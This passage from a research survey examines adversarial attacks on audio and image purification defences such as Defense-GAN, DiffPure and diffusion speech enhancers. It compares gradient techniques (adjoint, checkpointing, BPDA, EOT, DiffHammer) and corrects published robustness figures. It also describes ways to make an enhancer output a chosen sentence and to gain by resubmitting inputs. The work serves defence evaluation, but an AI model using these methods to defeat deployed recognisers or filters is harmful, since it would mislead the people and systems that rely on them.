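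Fine-tuning recovers 40 points but loses eight on clean speech, and the pipeline still performs much worse than an adversarially trained classifier. Joshi and colleagues found the reverse for sentences, where fine-tuning only the denoiser gave far fewer errors than fine-tuning only the recogniser. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their denoiser for only 1,000 updates of 20 recordings each. The denoiser was also only a baseline in their paper, so they probably tuned it less than if it had been their main proposal.

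### How Defense-GAN fell on images

Guessing among ten digits would give about 10% accuracy, so the WaveGAN version fails even without an attack. Its 0% accuracy under PGD is therefore weak evidence about whether searching a generator can protect a classifier. *Defense-GAN* (2018), which introduced the method for images, warns that a poorly trained GAN will lower accuracy on both original and adversarial inputs.

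Handwritten digits are easier to generate, so the image experiments give a better test. The Defense-GAN paper reports an adaptive attack that unrolls the search, treating each gradient step as another layer of a very deep network. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. No classifier can withstand unlimited changes to its input, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that unrolling had broken the gradient.

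They avoided the search altogether by looking for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The left-hand term keeps the generated image close to the original x. The other term, weighted by c, is small when the classifier misclassifies the generated image. The attacker differentiates through the generator only once per step, so the gradient stays usable. This attack succeeded on every image, with perturbations about 1.46 times as large as those needed against the classifier alone.

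A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it exactly, so the principle behind Defense-GAN offers little protection. The real search is imperfect and shifts the image slightly, which was enough to make these examples fail. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the actual system with identity BPDA and reduced its accuracy only to 55%.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) finished the job in a later revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They also search among the generator's outputs, but they add a random shift of fixed length to each candidate and maximise the classifier's average error over many such shifts:

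maximise over z: E[ L( C(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), y ) ], with G(z) within the budget around x

C is the classifier, τ is Gaussian noise and σ sets the length of the shift, which simulates errors in the search. An image that fools the classifier despite these shifts will probably also fool it after the real search. Accuracy fell to 3% under the same budget that had previously left it at 55%, and to 5% with Defense-GAN's recommended settings.

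A speech generator too weak to reproduce real recordings ruins clean speech, as WaveGAN did, but one that reproduces them closely may also be able to produce adversarial versions, which the search would then pass on. A speech GAN may not be as easy to break as a digit generator, but Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested their class-conditional GAN with BPDA, the kind of attack that only lowered accuracy to 55% on images.

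### Attacks on what the enhancer outputs

The attacks so far use the recogniser to decide how to change the sound, but Makarov and colleagues attack the enhancer alone. They take a noisy recording of one sentence and a clean recording of another, and look for a perturbation that makes the enhancer turn the noisy recording into the clean one. If this works, a person listening to the enhanced speech hears the wrong sentence, and any recogniser placed after the enhancer transcribes the wrong sentence too.

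The attack minimises the squared difference between the enhancer's output and the attacker's sentence, taking 150 gradient steps for each of 100 pairs. An L2 budget limits the total energy of the perturbation. A model of human hearing estimates the threshold below which the perturbation would go unnoticed at each frequency and moment, and the attack takes smaller steps where the perturbation is close to that threshold. A tolerance setting allows the perturbation to exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels.

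Makarov and colleagues compared three enhancers built on the same type of network. One maps the noisy spectrogram directly to a clean one, another estimates a mask to multiply the noisy spectrogram by, and the third is a diffusion model, SGMSE+, that runs 25 reverse steps. Backpropagating through 25 steps would normally require storing the network's internal values for each step. They instead used checkpointing, which discards those values on the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the computation, but memory use hardly depends on the number of steps, and the gradient is exact. Guo and colleagues, who ran out of memory when they tried to attack WavePurifier, could have tried the same technique.

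The table gives the word error rate of the enhanced speech against the attacker's sentence, averaged over five versions of Whisper. A low rate means a successful attack. The limited attacks have an L2 budget of 10 and a tolerance of 20 dB.

| Enhancer | Limits | WER against the attacker's sentence | Recording relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | None | 2% | −2.9 dB |
| Diffusion | None | 47% | −11.0 dB |
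| Direct mapping | Yes | 20% | 12.9 dB |
| Mask | Yes | 23% | 12.9 dB |
| Diffusion | Yes | 80% | 7.9 dB |

An attacker can thus make an ordinary enhancer replace one sentence with another using a perturbation about a quarter as strong as the recording, though the perturbation is audible at that level. Setting the tolerance to zero pushed the perturbation towards staying below the estimated hearing threshold, but the error rate then rose above 130% for both direct mapping and masking, and the output no longer carried the attacker's sentence.

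Ruining a denoiser's output seems to be easier than controlling it. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) made four recent denoisers output gibberish by adding noise that listeners generally could not detect. Their targeted attacks mostly failed, as did attempts to transfer a perturbation from one denoiser to another. A purifier built from such a network could therefore give an attacker a new way to make a recogniser fail, even if it blocked every attempt to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase.

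Makarov and colleagues conclude that diffusion enhancers with random sampling are robust by design. As evidence, they report that freezing the sampler's random draws during the attack lowered the error rate measured against the attacker's sentence from 47% to 27%, meaning the output came closer to that sentence. The rate was also higher with more reverse steps, at 22% with 15 steps and 57% with 35.

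The unlimited attack undermines this conclusion. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can subtract the original recording and add the target sentence. The enhancer then receives clean speech and should return it almost unchanged, so the error rate should be close to zero. If the two recordings are equally loud, this perturbation is about 3 dB stronger than the original. The attack on the diffusion model produced one 11 dB stronger and still got nearly half the target words wrong, so it failed to find a quieter and far more accurate solution.

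Optimisation worked poorly against the diffusion model, and freezing the noise only partly solved the problem. Random draws make each gradient less reliable, which can make a system look more robust in a test than it is, and Makarov and colleagues do not describe averaging over several draws per step. Their results show that this attack works much less well on a diffusion enhancer than on the other two, but not how well a better-optimised attack would do.

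## Image studies that corrected the gradient

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure, the image purifier that Wu and colleagues later adapted into AudioPure, kept 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, which is enough to reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) tested the same purifier with the same type of classifier and the same limit on colour changes, and robust accuracy fell to 41.76%. Most of the difference comes from how the attacker computed the gradient.

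DiffPure adds noise to an image over 100 steps and removes it over another 100. If colour values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the perturbation budget. When a perturbation uses the whole budget, the clean and attacked images are still about ten standard deviations apart after the noise is added, by the calculation used earlier for one second of audio. The noise alone therefore cannot hide the perturbation, as with AudioPure at a depth of 3.

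### The adjoint method

Backpropagation through DiffPure multiplies the gradient by the Jacobian of each denoising step, from the last step to the first. Each Jacobian depends on the step's input image and the network's internal values, so software normally stores both during the forward run. Memory use grows proportionally with the number of steps, and 100 steps of a large network need more memory than most graphics cards have.

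Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous equation and solves it a second time in the opposite direction:

1. Run the purifier and keep only the purified image and the random noise that the run used.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the purified image.
3. Starting from the purified image, undo one denoising step to estimate the image as it was before that step.
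4. Use the network's Jacobian to carry the gradient back across the same step, and repeat until reaching the noised image.
5. Multiply by √ᾱ, the factor by which noising shrank the input, to get the gradient for the attacked image.

Memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps, but running the equation backwards undoes the steps exactly only if they are infinitely small.

Suppose a one-variable purifier changes x at the rate −x² and takes a step of length 0.1 from x = 1. The step ends at 1 − 0.1 × 1² = 0.9, and its true derivative is 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.8. The adjoint method stores only the endpoint, 0.9, so it undoes the step using the rate there. This gives a starting point of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.981 instead of 1, and a derivative of 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.82 instead of 0.8. The next step back starts from 0.981, so errors can build up.

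In effect, the adjoint method estimates the gradient of an ideal purifier with infinitely small steps, while the attacker needs the gradient of the purifier that actually runs. Nie and colleagues note that the two match closely if the numerical error is small. They call the result a full gradient, but an attack that uses it is not a full-gradient attack in the strict sense. (Wu and colleagues later used the adjoint method on AudioPure.)

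### A shorter purifier for the attacker

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared adjoint and exact gradients on a version of DiffPure that takes only ten denoising steps and adds no fresh noise during them. Ten steps fit in memory, which made exact backpropagation possible. Both attacks used 200 steps of PGD with 20 EOT samples per step, on 512 images. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint gradient and 35.96% with the exact one. Because only the gradient differed, this is the clearest evidence that the adjoint method overstated DiffPure's robustness.

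The standard DiffPure takes 100 steps, but a 40 GB GPU could hold only 20 in memory for backpropagation. Lee and Kim therefore backpropagated through a surrogate, a purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer, longer steps. They then tested the resulting adversarial images on the full 100-step purifier.

| Gradient used against standard DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adjoint | 74.38% |
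| Surrogate, 4 steps | 62.93% |
| Surrogate, 10 steps | 50.12% |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | 46.84% |

Longer surrogates made the attack stronger, so exact gradients would probably have lowered the score further. Shortening the surrogate mattered much less for the version without fresh noise, where a four-step surrogate gave 36.41%, almost the same as with the exact gradient.

A second weakness of Nie and colleagues' original evaluation was its use of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that works well against adversarially trained classifiers. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points more than under PGD with EOT.

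These corrections reversed the ranking of defences. DiffPure had appeared to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.44 percentage points. Lee and Kim found that, under PGD, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84%, compared with 66.01% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same size. Putting a diffusion purifier in front of a larger adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

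Lee and Kim also proposed a purifier that cleans the image eight times in sequence, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones. They report a robustness of 55.82%, the lowest score among six surrogates. But the purifier takes 470 denoising steps and the surrogate that produced this score takes seven, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the purifier's robustness.

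### Recomputing instead of storing

An attacker can compute the exact gradient without storing all of the network's internal values. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, run the purifier once and store only the image between each pair of steps, which takes far less memory. Then, working backward, they load each stored image, rerun the step that follows it, compute that step's gradient and free the memory. They call this segment-wise forwarding-backwarding, and it cut memory use more than tenfold. It is a form of gradient checkpointing, which Makarov and colleagues also used on their diffusion speech enhancer.

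Du and colleagues checkpoint every denoising step and store its random noise, because the rerun must repeat the original run exactly. In their checks, the result matched ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million. They also timed the main methods against DiffPure with 20 EOT samples, all on the same hardware.

| Method | Whose gradient it computes | Memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
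| Adjoint | An idealised purifier's, approximately | Constant | 23 minutes |
| Surrogate | A shorter purifier's | Grows with the surrogate's steps | 4 minutes |
| Checkpointing | The real purifier's | Nearly constant | 18 minutes |

Checkpointing runs every step twice, but on this hardware it was still faster than the adjoint method, which was also no more accurate. Du and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 attacks on 12 GB cards, which have barely more memory than the card on which Guo and colleagues ran out of memory, though one experiment on DiffPure took nine days.

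### An extra loss, and a dispute about it

Kang and colleagues worried that the gradient would vanish or explode across thousands of network layers, so they added a deviated-reconstruction loss. At several denoising steps, this loss pushes the image away from its counterpart at the same noise level in the noising process. This gives the attack a signal that doesn't have to pass back from the classifier. They reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure and 54.69% for a similar purifier built on a discrete diffusion model, both at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

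Du and colleagues reran this attack, purified each finished image 50 times to get a stable prediction, and measured 61.57% and 67.65%. They argue that the attack never used the true gradient, partly because the extra loss makes the gradient approximate. That objection is not quite right, because an attacker can differentiate any loss exactly, although a different loss may make the attack less effective. More seriously, they report that the attack on DiffPure still relies on the adjoint method, so recomputation did not correct the gradient in that case.

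The exact attack by Du and colleagues uses only the classifier's ordinary loss and does much better, at 41.76% and 35.48%. A gradient computed through 100 denoising steps is evidently still good enough to guide an attack.

### Enough steps and enough samples

Even an exact gradient describes only one random run of the purifier. *ADBM* argues that earlier attacks on DiffPure were too weak, even with checkpointing, because they took too few PGD steps or averaged over too few EOT samples. Its own attack combines checkpointing with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples per step. Each run uses the denoising network 100 times, so attacking one image takes 100 × 200 × 20 = 400,000 uses.

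This attack left DiffPure with 45.83% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs on 512 images. Under an earlier checkpointed attack, the paper reports 53.52%. Doubling the samples to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%, so adding more of either no longer helped the attack. But no run with fewer steps or samples isolates their effect, so other differences between the two attacks may explain part of the eight-point gap.

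The score is also hard to compare directly with most others, because *ADBM* used the WideResNet-70-16 classifier, while most other tests used the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Lee and Kim tested both, and DiffPure scored about four points higher with the larger one.

| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Gradient | Classifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | Smaller | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
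| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | Smaller | PGD, 200 steps, 20 samples | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | Larger | PGD, 200 steps, 20 samples | 51.13% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Checkpointed | Larger | PGD, 200 steps, 20 samples | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Checkpointed | Smaller | PGD, 100 steps, 20 samples | 41.76% |

The two checkpointed results nearly match once four points are allowed for the classifier. Because different groups obtained them on different images, their agreement is better evidence than either score alone.

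*ADBM* also tested whether a long denoising process improves robustness. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 41.21% when it denoised in 100 steps and 41.41% when it denoised in one. Clean accuracy was 93.50% with 100 steps and 91.80% with one. The extra steps greatly increased the compute needed to attack the purifier but didn't make it more robust. An evaluator without enough compute for the full attack could learn a lot by attacking a one-step version.

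Attacks that do not use gradients would not have revealed the problem. *ADBM* reports that DiffPure kept 91% to 93% accuracy on photographs of house numbers under three query-based attacks and a transfer attack. On the same dataset and at the same budget of 8/255, PGD through Lee and Kim's surrogate reduced its accuracy to 34.30%. The two tests used different purifier settings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

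### The most recent figures

Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 41.76% under ordinary PGD and 42.75% under a version with an adaptive step size, a difference well within sampling error. They also reran the older surrogate and adjoint attacks and purified each finished adversarial image 50 times. Accuracy was 50.59% under the surrogate attack. On a small sample, the adjoint attack only reduced accuracy from 93.33% on clean images to 91.67%.

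The ImageNet evaluation used 50 PGD steps, 20 EOT samples and a perturbation budget of 4/255. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 22% with a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported. With a wider network, it was 34%, compared with their 44.39%. The lower figures come from only 100 images, so each could be off by eight or nine points.

Another test by Du and colleagues shows that exact differentiation can still give a useless gradient. An energy-based purifier cleans an image by moving it in 1,500 steps along the gradient of a network's output, with a little random noise added at each step. Differentiating a step requires the network's second derivative. The original network's activation function consists of two straight lines, so that derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the exact gradient of the purifier is the identity. After they retrained the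 network with a smooth activation, robust accuracy was 49.80% under identity BPDA and 6.08% under the exact attack.

The 6.08% figure is for the retrained purifier, and the original still scored 53.5% in their tests. An attacker could try using the smooth version's gradient against the original. Diffusion purifiers avoid this problem because they use the network's output directly, so the attacker needs only its first derivative.

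Newer purifiers are easier to test with exact gradients. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) use at most 38 noise levels, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, which they describe as a record for both purification and adversarial training. But that score comes from AutoAttack, which was much weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure, and their PGD tests on ImageNet use only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. The 44.23% is therefore not comparable with the 22% that Du and colleagues measured for DiffPure.

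Diffusion purification still provides some robustness under the corrected scores, since an undefended classifier scores 0% at the same budget on CIFAR-10. It is also more robust than adversarial training to unfamiliar kinds of perturbation. In *ADBM*, the best adversarially trained classifier scored 70.72% under the L-infinity attacks it was trained on, but only 28.98% under an L2 budget and 8.48% under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all changes. DiffPure scored 42.2%, 60.8% and 44.3% respectively.

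### Why identity BPDA fails on diffusion purifiers

Before 2022, evaluators of purifiers mostly used identity BPDA. Lee and Kim compared it with backpropagation on four defences. They used exact gradients for ADP, an early score-based purifier with at most eight steps, and for DISCO, a network that predicts each pixel's clean colour from its surroundings. They used surrogates for DiffPure and for GDMP, a diffusion purifier that cleans each image four times.

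| Purifier | Robust accuracy, identity BPDA | Robust accuracy, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which compares what different purifiers do to a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression return something close to the input, so treating them as the identity is a fair approximation. The approximation fails for diffusion purifiers because they redraw parts of the image even when there is nothing to remove.

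BPDA needs a change in the purifier's input to cause a similar change in its output, but the output doesn't have to look like the input. For example, a purifier that brightened every image by a fixed amount would alter the picture, yet its gradient would be exactly the identity.

Wang and colleagues also produced maps that come closer to measuring this. They added five random patterns of small positive and negative changes to an image and recorded how each purifier's output responded. With diffusion purifiers, many pixels moved in the same direction whether the change was positive or negative, which suggests the output was not following the input. But they measured all five responses against one baseline, an average of ten random runs. Any randomness left in that baseline would shift all five responses the same way, so the maps may exaggerate the effect.

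Their attack results only partly fit the explanation. They computed perturbations on a three-step diffusion purifier followed by a ResNet-50 classifier, with a budget of 4/255, 40 PGD steps and 5 EOT samples. They then passed the perturbed images through other purifiers. The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier got wrong.

| Purifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Identity BPDA | Backpropagation through the three steps |
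|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 64.0 | 91.2 |

Identity BPDA worked well on the filters and poorly on DiffPure, as expected. But SSNI and MimicDiffusion are diffusion purifiers too, and BPDA did more damage to SSNI than to JPEG. The attacks are also transfer attacks, so the table doesn't show how BPDA would perform if the attacker ran each purifier directly.

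Lee and Kim's results conflict more sharply with the explanation. DISCO is not a diffusion model, yet BPDA overstated its robustness by 47 points. Their experiments with GDMP are even harder to reconcile with the explanation. GDMP uses guidance to pull the image back towards the input during denoising. If BPDA worked because the purified image was close to the input, attacks should have become stronger as guidance improved the match. Lee and Kim tested guidance based on squared distance, guidance based on structural similarity, and no guidance.

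| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Identity BPDA | Backpropagation through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared distance | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The BPDA scores barely change, while real robustness falls from 38.44% to 6.88%. A developer who relied on BPDA would have chosen structural similarity, because it gives the best clean accuracy with almost no apparent loss of robustness, but it is the weakest of the three defences.

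## Image studies that tested the randomness

A purifier's randomness both hinders and helps an attacker. It makes the gradients noisy, and a perturbation that works on one random draw may fail on the next. But every submission also gets a fresh draw, so an input that fails the first time may succeed if resubmitted.

Averaging gradients over several runs (EOT) reduces their noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 69.04% with one run per step and 55.96% with ten. With 200 steps and 20 runs per step, it fell to 48.93%.

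### Submitting the same input again

Suppose the defended pipeline gets a particular adversarial input wrong with probability p on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N submissions is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If an attack works with probability p = 0.1 on each submission and the attacker sends the same file ten times, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

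*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this advantage the "Nag Factor". A deterministic defence avoids this because it gives the same answer every time. Lucas and colleagues also found the effect in randomized smoothing. A classifier that took votes over 100 noisy copies still lost accuracy as the attacker kept trying if it drew new noise for each vote, but not if it reused the same 100 noises.

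How much this matters depends on the system. One success is enough to get past a login, but the operator can lock the account after a few failures. A spam filter may have no practical way to limit attempts.

The formula applies to one input at a time, so it gives the wrong answer if p is an average over many inputs. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested DiffPure on clean images and found that a single run was right 90.98% of the time on average. If every image had that same chance, 39% would be classified correctly in all ten runs. The actual figure was 76.56%, because the failures were concentrated in a minority of images. Requiring ten correct runs still lowered accuracy by 14 points without any attack, so a low ten-run score under attack is not entirely due to the attack.

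### When the attacker knows the noise

To find out how much of the protection comes from randomness, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise that the purifier would use in the test, which makes the purifier a fixed function for the attacker. They tested a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model on 1,024 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
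|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added to the input | 45.41% |
| Noise added during the reverse steps | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The purifier adds as much noise in the last row as in the first, so covering the perturbation with noise cannot explain most of the protection. The difference is whether the attacker can predict the noise. Liu and colleagues also tested DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise during the reverse steps. An attacker who knows the input noise can predict that purifier completely, and it lost nearly all its robustness.

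Liu and Wei ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% with EOT. It fell to 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. On ImageNet, fixing the noise lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. That attack used BPDA, so an attack with exact gradients might have lowered accuracy further.

An earlier experiment by Lucas and colleagues appears to contradict these results. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 67% when it reused one noise pattern and 88% when it drew fresh noise, and alternating between three patterns was enough to match fresh noise. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising. But 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so their attack barely worked even against fresh noise. They ran DiffPure's published code, which presumably computed gradients with the inaccurate adjoint method. They also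 describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although the reverse steps add noise too. If they didn't fix that noise as well, the attacker still couldn't predict the purifier's output.

Assuming that the attacker knows the noise is too strong for most deployments. The attacker would need the seed or internal state of the random number generator, and an operator can use a generator designed to keep these secret. Under the usual threat model, where the attacker doesn't know the noise, the better estimate for Liu and colleagues' purifier is 41.02%, which they measured with 200 PGD steps and 20 runs per step. The 16.80% figure, which assumes known noise, is still useful for understanding how the defence works.

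An operator could have the purifier use the same secret noise every time, so that attackers would gain nothing by resubmitting an input. However, the steadier output would make query-based attacks easier, and if the seed leaked, the purifier would keep only the robustness it has against attackers who know the noise.

Researchers disagree about whether the protection from unknown noise is real. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking, meaning that the attack fails because its gradients are poor. Liu and colleagues think that no single perturbation works well against every draw of the noise. To test this, they had an attacker compute one perturbation from the average gradient over 128 known sets of noise. It raised the classifier's loss only moderately, while a perturbation fitted to one known set raised it sharply. This result supports their view only weakly, because the attack took a single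 gradient step and the test covered only 128 images.

### How strongly the purifier compresses

Liu and Wei divide a purifier's robust accuracy into the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise and the extra accuracy gained when the attacker doesn't.

To study the extra accuracy, they compared perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Perturbations optimised for two different draws of noise had an average similarity of 0.08. EOT perturbations had a slightly higher similarity, 0.17, to those optimised for the noise used in the test. Across the attacks they tried, the extra accuracy was smaller when the similarity was higher.

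They describe EOT as a transfer attack because it optimises against an average over many runs but is tested on only one. That is accurate, but it doesn't make EOT a poor attack. An attacker who cannot predict the random draw should maximise the average chance of failure, and the perturbation that does this best need not resemble the best one for a particular draw. A low similarity could therefore result from real protection or from poor gradients.

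The accuracy that remains with fixed noise depends on how much the purifier shrinks differences between its inputs. Liu and Wei measure this with a compression rate:

CR = ‖P(x + δ) − P(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

Both runs of the purifier P use the same noise, and δ is a small random perturbation. For the standard purifier, CR is 0.231, so purification shrinks a perturbation to less than a quarter of its original length. Purification can therefore protect an image while moving it further from the clean original, because with the same noise the purifier moves the clean and attacked images to almost the same new place.

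Liu and Wei also use the compression rate to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. For each purified clean image, they find the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier alone. They then count the images for which an attack's perturbation, once shrunk by the purifier, would be too small to fool the classifier. The table compares these predictions with the results of fixed-noise attacks on CIFAR-10.

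| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse steps only, no noise added to the input | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Standard, with noise added in both directions | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

A fairly small difference in compression has a large effect on robustness, which is also why purification depth matters. At 10 steps, the standard purifier has a compression rate of 0.552 and a robust accuracy of 0.1%, while at 150 steps the rate is 0.201 and robust accuracy is 35.3%.

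The noising process shrinks differences only to about 90% of their length, and the rest of the shrinkage comes from the denoising network. The network's score points towards more probable images, so nearby inputs tend to converge. This removes changes that make an image look unnatural but largely preserves changes that turn one natural image into another. An attacker with good gradients can search for changes that are better preserved, which may be why the predictions are too high for two of the three purifiers.

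Liu and colleagues tried to strengthen the denoising by training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations. They first replaced the values in each perturbation with random Gaussian values in the same rank order, so that it looked more like the noise diffusion models are normally trained on. The training raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under their 200-step attack. It also improved robustness in the fixed-noise tests, so the gain did not come only from unpredictability.

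Some purifiers use no randomness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked deterministic image codecs placed in front of an ImageNet classifier. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 34.50% with a learned codec set to produce realistic images, 16.30% with the same codec at a less realistic setting, and 5.19% with JPEG. This robustness did not come from unpredictable noise, but it could be lower than these figures suggest because the attacks apparently used only ten PGD steps.

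### When averaging gradients fails

EOT averages gradients over runs of the purifier, which assumes that one perturbation can fool most runs. DiffHammer starts from the possibility that different runs have different weaknesses, in which case averaging can produce a perturbation that fools none of them.

In a simple example, a single number r describes the perturbation. The loss is −(r − 1)² in 60% of runs, where the best attack is r = 1, and −(r + 1)² in the other 40%, where the best attack is r = −1. The classifier fails only when r is within 0.5 of the best value for that run. The average loss is highest at r = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, where the classifier never fails. An attacker who ignored the smaller group and chose r = 1 would succeed 60% of the time.

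Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if two groups of runs have best perturbations far enough apart, attacking the average is less effective than attacking one group. They assume that the loss in each group has a single well-shaped peak, as in the example, but a neural network's loss may not have this shape.

DiffHammer searches for the largest group of runs that one perturbation can fool. At each step, it estimates how likely each sampled run is to fail under a shared perturbation, then gives more weight to the gradients of the runs more likely to fail. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purified images and backpropagates the result through one representative run. This shortcut assumes that the runs respond similarly to changes in the input, which seems to conflict with the idea that they have different weaknesses.

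At a budget of 4/255, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's average accuracy over runs to 66.62%, while PGD with EOT lowered it to 69.80%. The share of images that all ten runs classified correctly fell to 35.16% under DiffHammer and 41.02% under PGD. At 8/255 the gap in this share was wider, with 22.66% under DiffHammer and 36.91% under PGD. DiffHammer got most of the way to its final result within 26 steps, while PGD needed more than 110.

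Wang and colleagues also found that 46.3% of attacked images fooled DiffPure on some runs but not others, so the result of a single run on these images is partly luck. They calculate that testing each image once overstated robustness by 17.9 percentage points compared with submitting it ten times.

### Steering the diffusion model

To support their claim in *DiffBreak* that an attacker can steer the diffusion model itself, Kassis and colleagues write the chance of misclassification as an average over every path the reverse process could take. The gradient of that average passes through the denoising network at each step, so by following it, the attacker changes what the network does all along the path. (Their theorem describes this as optimising the network's weights. The weights stay the same, but the network's outputs change with its input.)

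If this is right, an ordinary attack with exact gradients should be effective, and special methods such as DiffHammer should add little. Kassis and colleagues tested this by rebuilding earlier attacks with corrected gradient code, since they had found errors in the existing implementations, including DiffHammer's. They attacked DiffPure on 256 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255 and scored it both by requiring all ten runs to be correct and by taking a majority vote over the ten.

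| Attack | All ten runs right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Exact gradients, ordinary loss | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack, rebuilt | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer, rebuilt | 10.16% | 38.28% |

Under the vote, DiffHammer beats the ordinary attack by only three images. On GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier, it does worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with the ordinary attack's 16.8%. These results support Kassis and colleagues, who also dismiss DiffHammer's lead in the ten-run column as random variation, but that lead is 18 of 256 images. DiffHammer may still help an attacker who needs only one success.

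The same work casts doubt on the idea that more randomness makes a better purifier. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but their evaluation did not differentiate through the guidance, the only route from the input to the output. When the gradient included that route, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 runs, and all 128 runs were correct on only 2.73% of images.

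### Taking a vote

Kassis and colleagues propose the majority vote as a better way to use a random purifier. The table shows why voting helps, using 11 runs to avoid ties and assuming that all wrong runs give the same wrong answer.

| Chance that one run fails | At least one failure in ten submissions, no vote | An 11-run vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | less than 0.0001% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
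| 30% | 97% | 8% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 75% |

The vote nearly eliminates occasional failures, but it raises the failure rate when a single run fails more than half the time. It also doesn't protect against resubmission, because each submission starts a new vote. If a single run fails 30% of the time, ten submissions give the attacker a 56% chance of winning at least one vote.

Du and colleagues combined the classifier's scores from 50 runs, much like a vote, and found that this could raise or lower accuracy. More runs make the outcome more certain, whether it is right or wrong. Under an L2 attack, DiffPure's accuracy rose from 70.00% with one run to 77.65% with 50. Under a stronger L-infinity attack on a similar purifier, accuracy fell from 41.56% to 35.48%.

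### An attack that defeats the vote

Standard attacks can change each pixel almost independently of its neighbours, producing fine-grained patterns that the purifier's noise easily disrupts. Kassis and colleagues instead spread their changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, so that the changes survive in more runs of the purifier.

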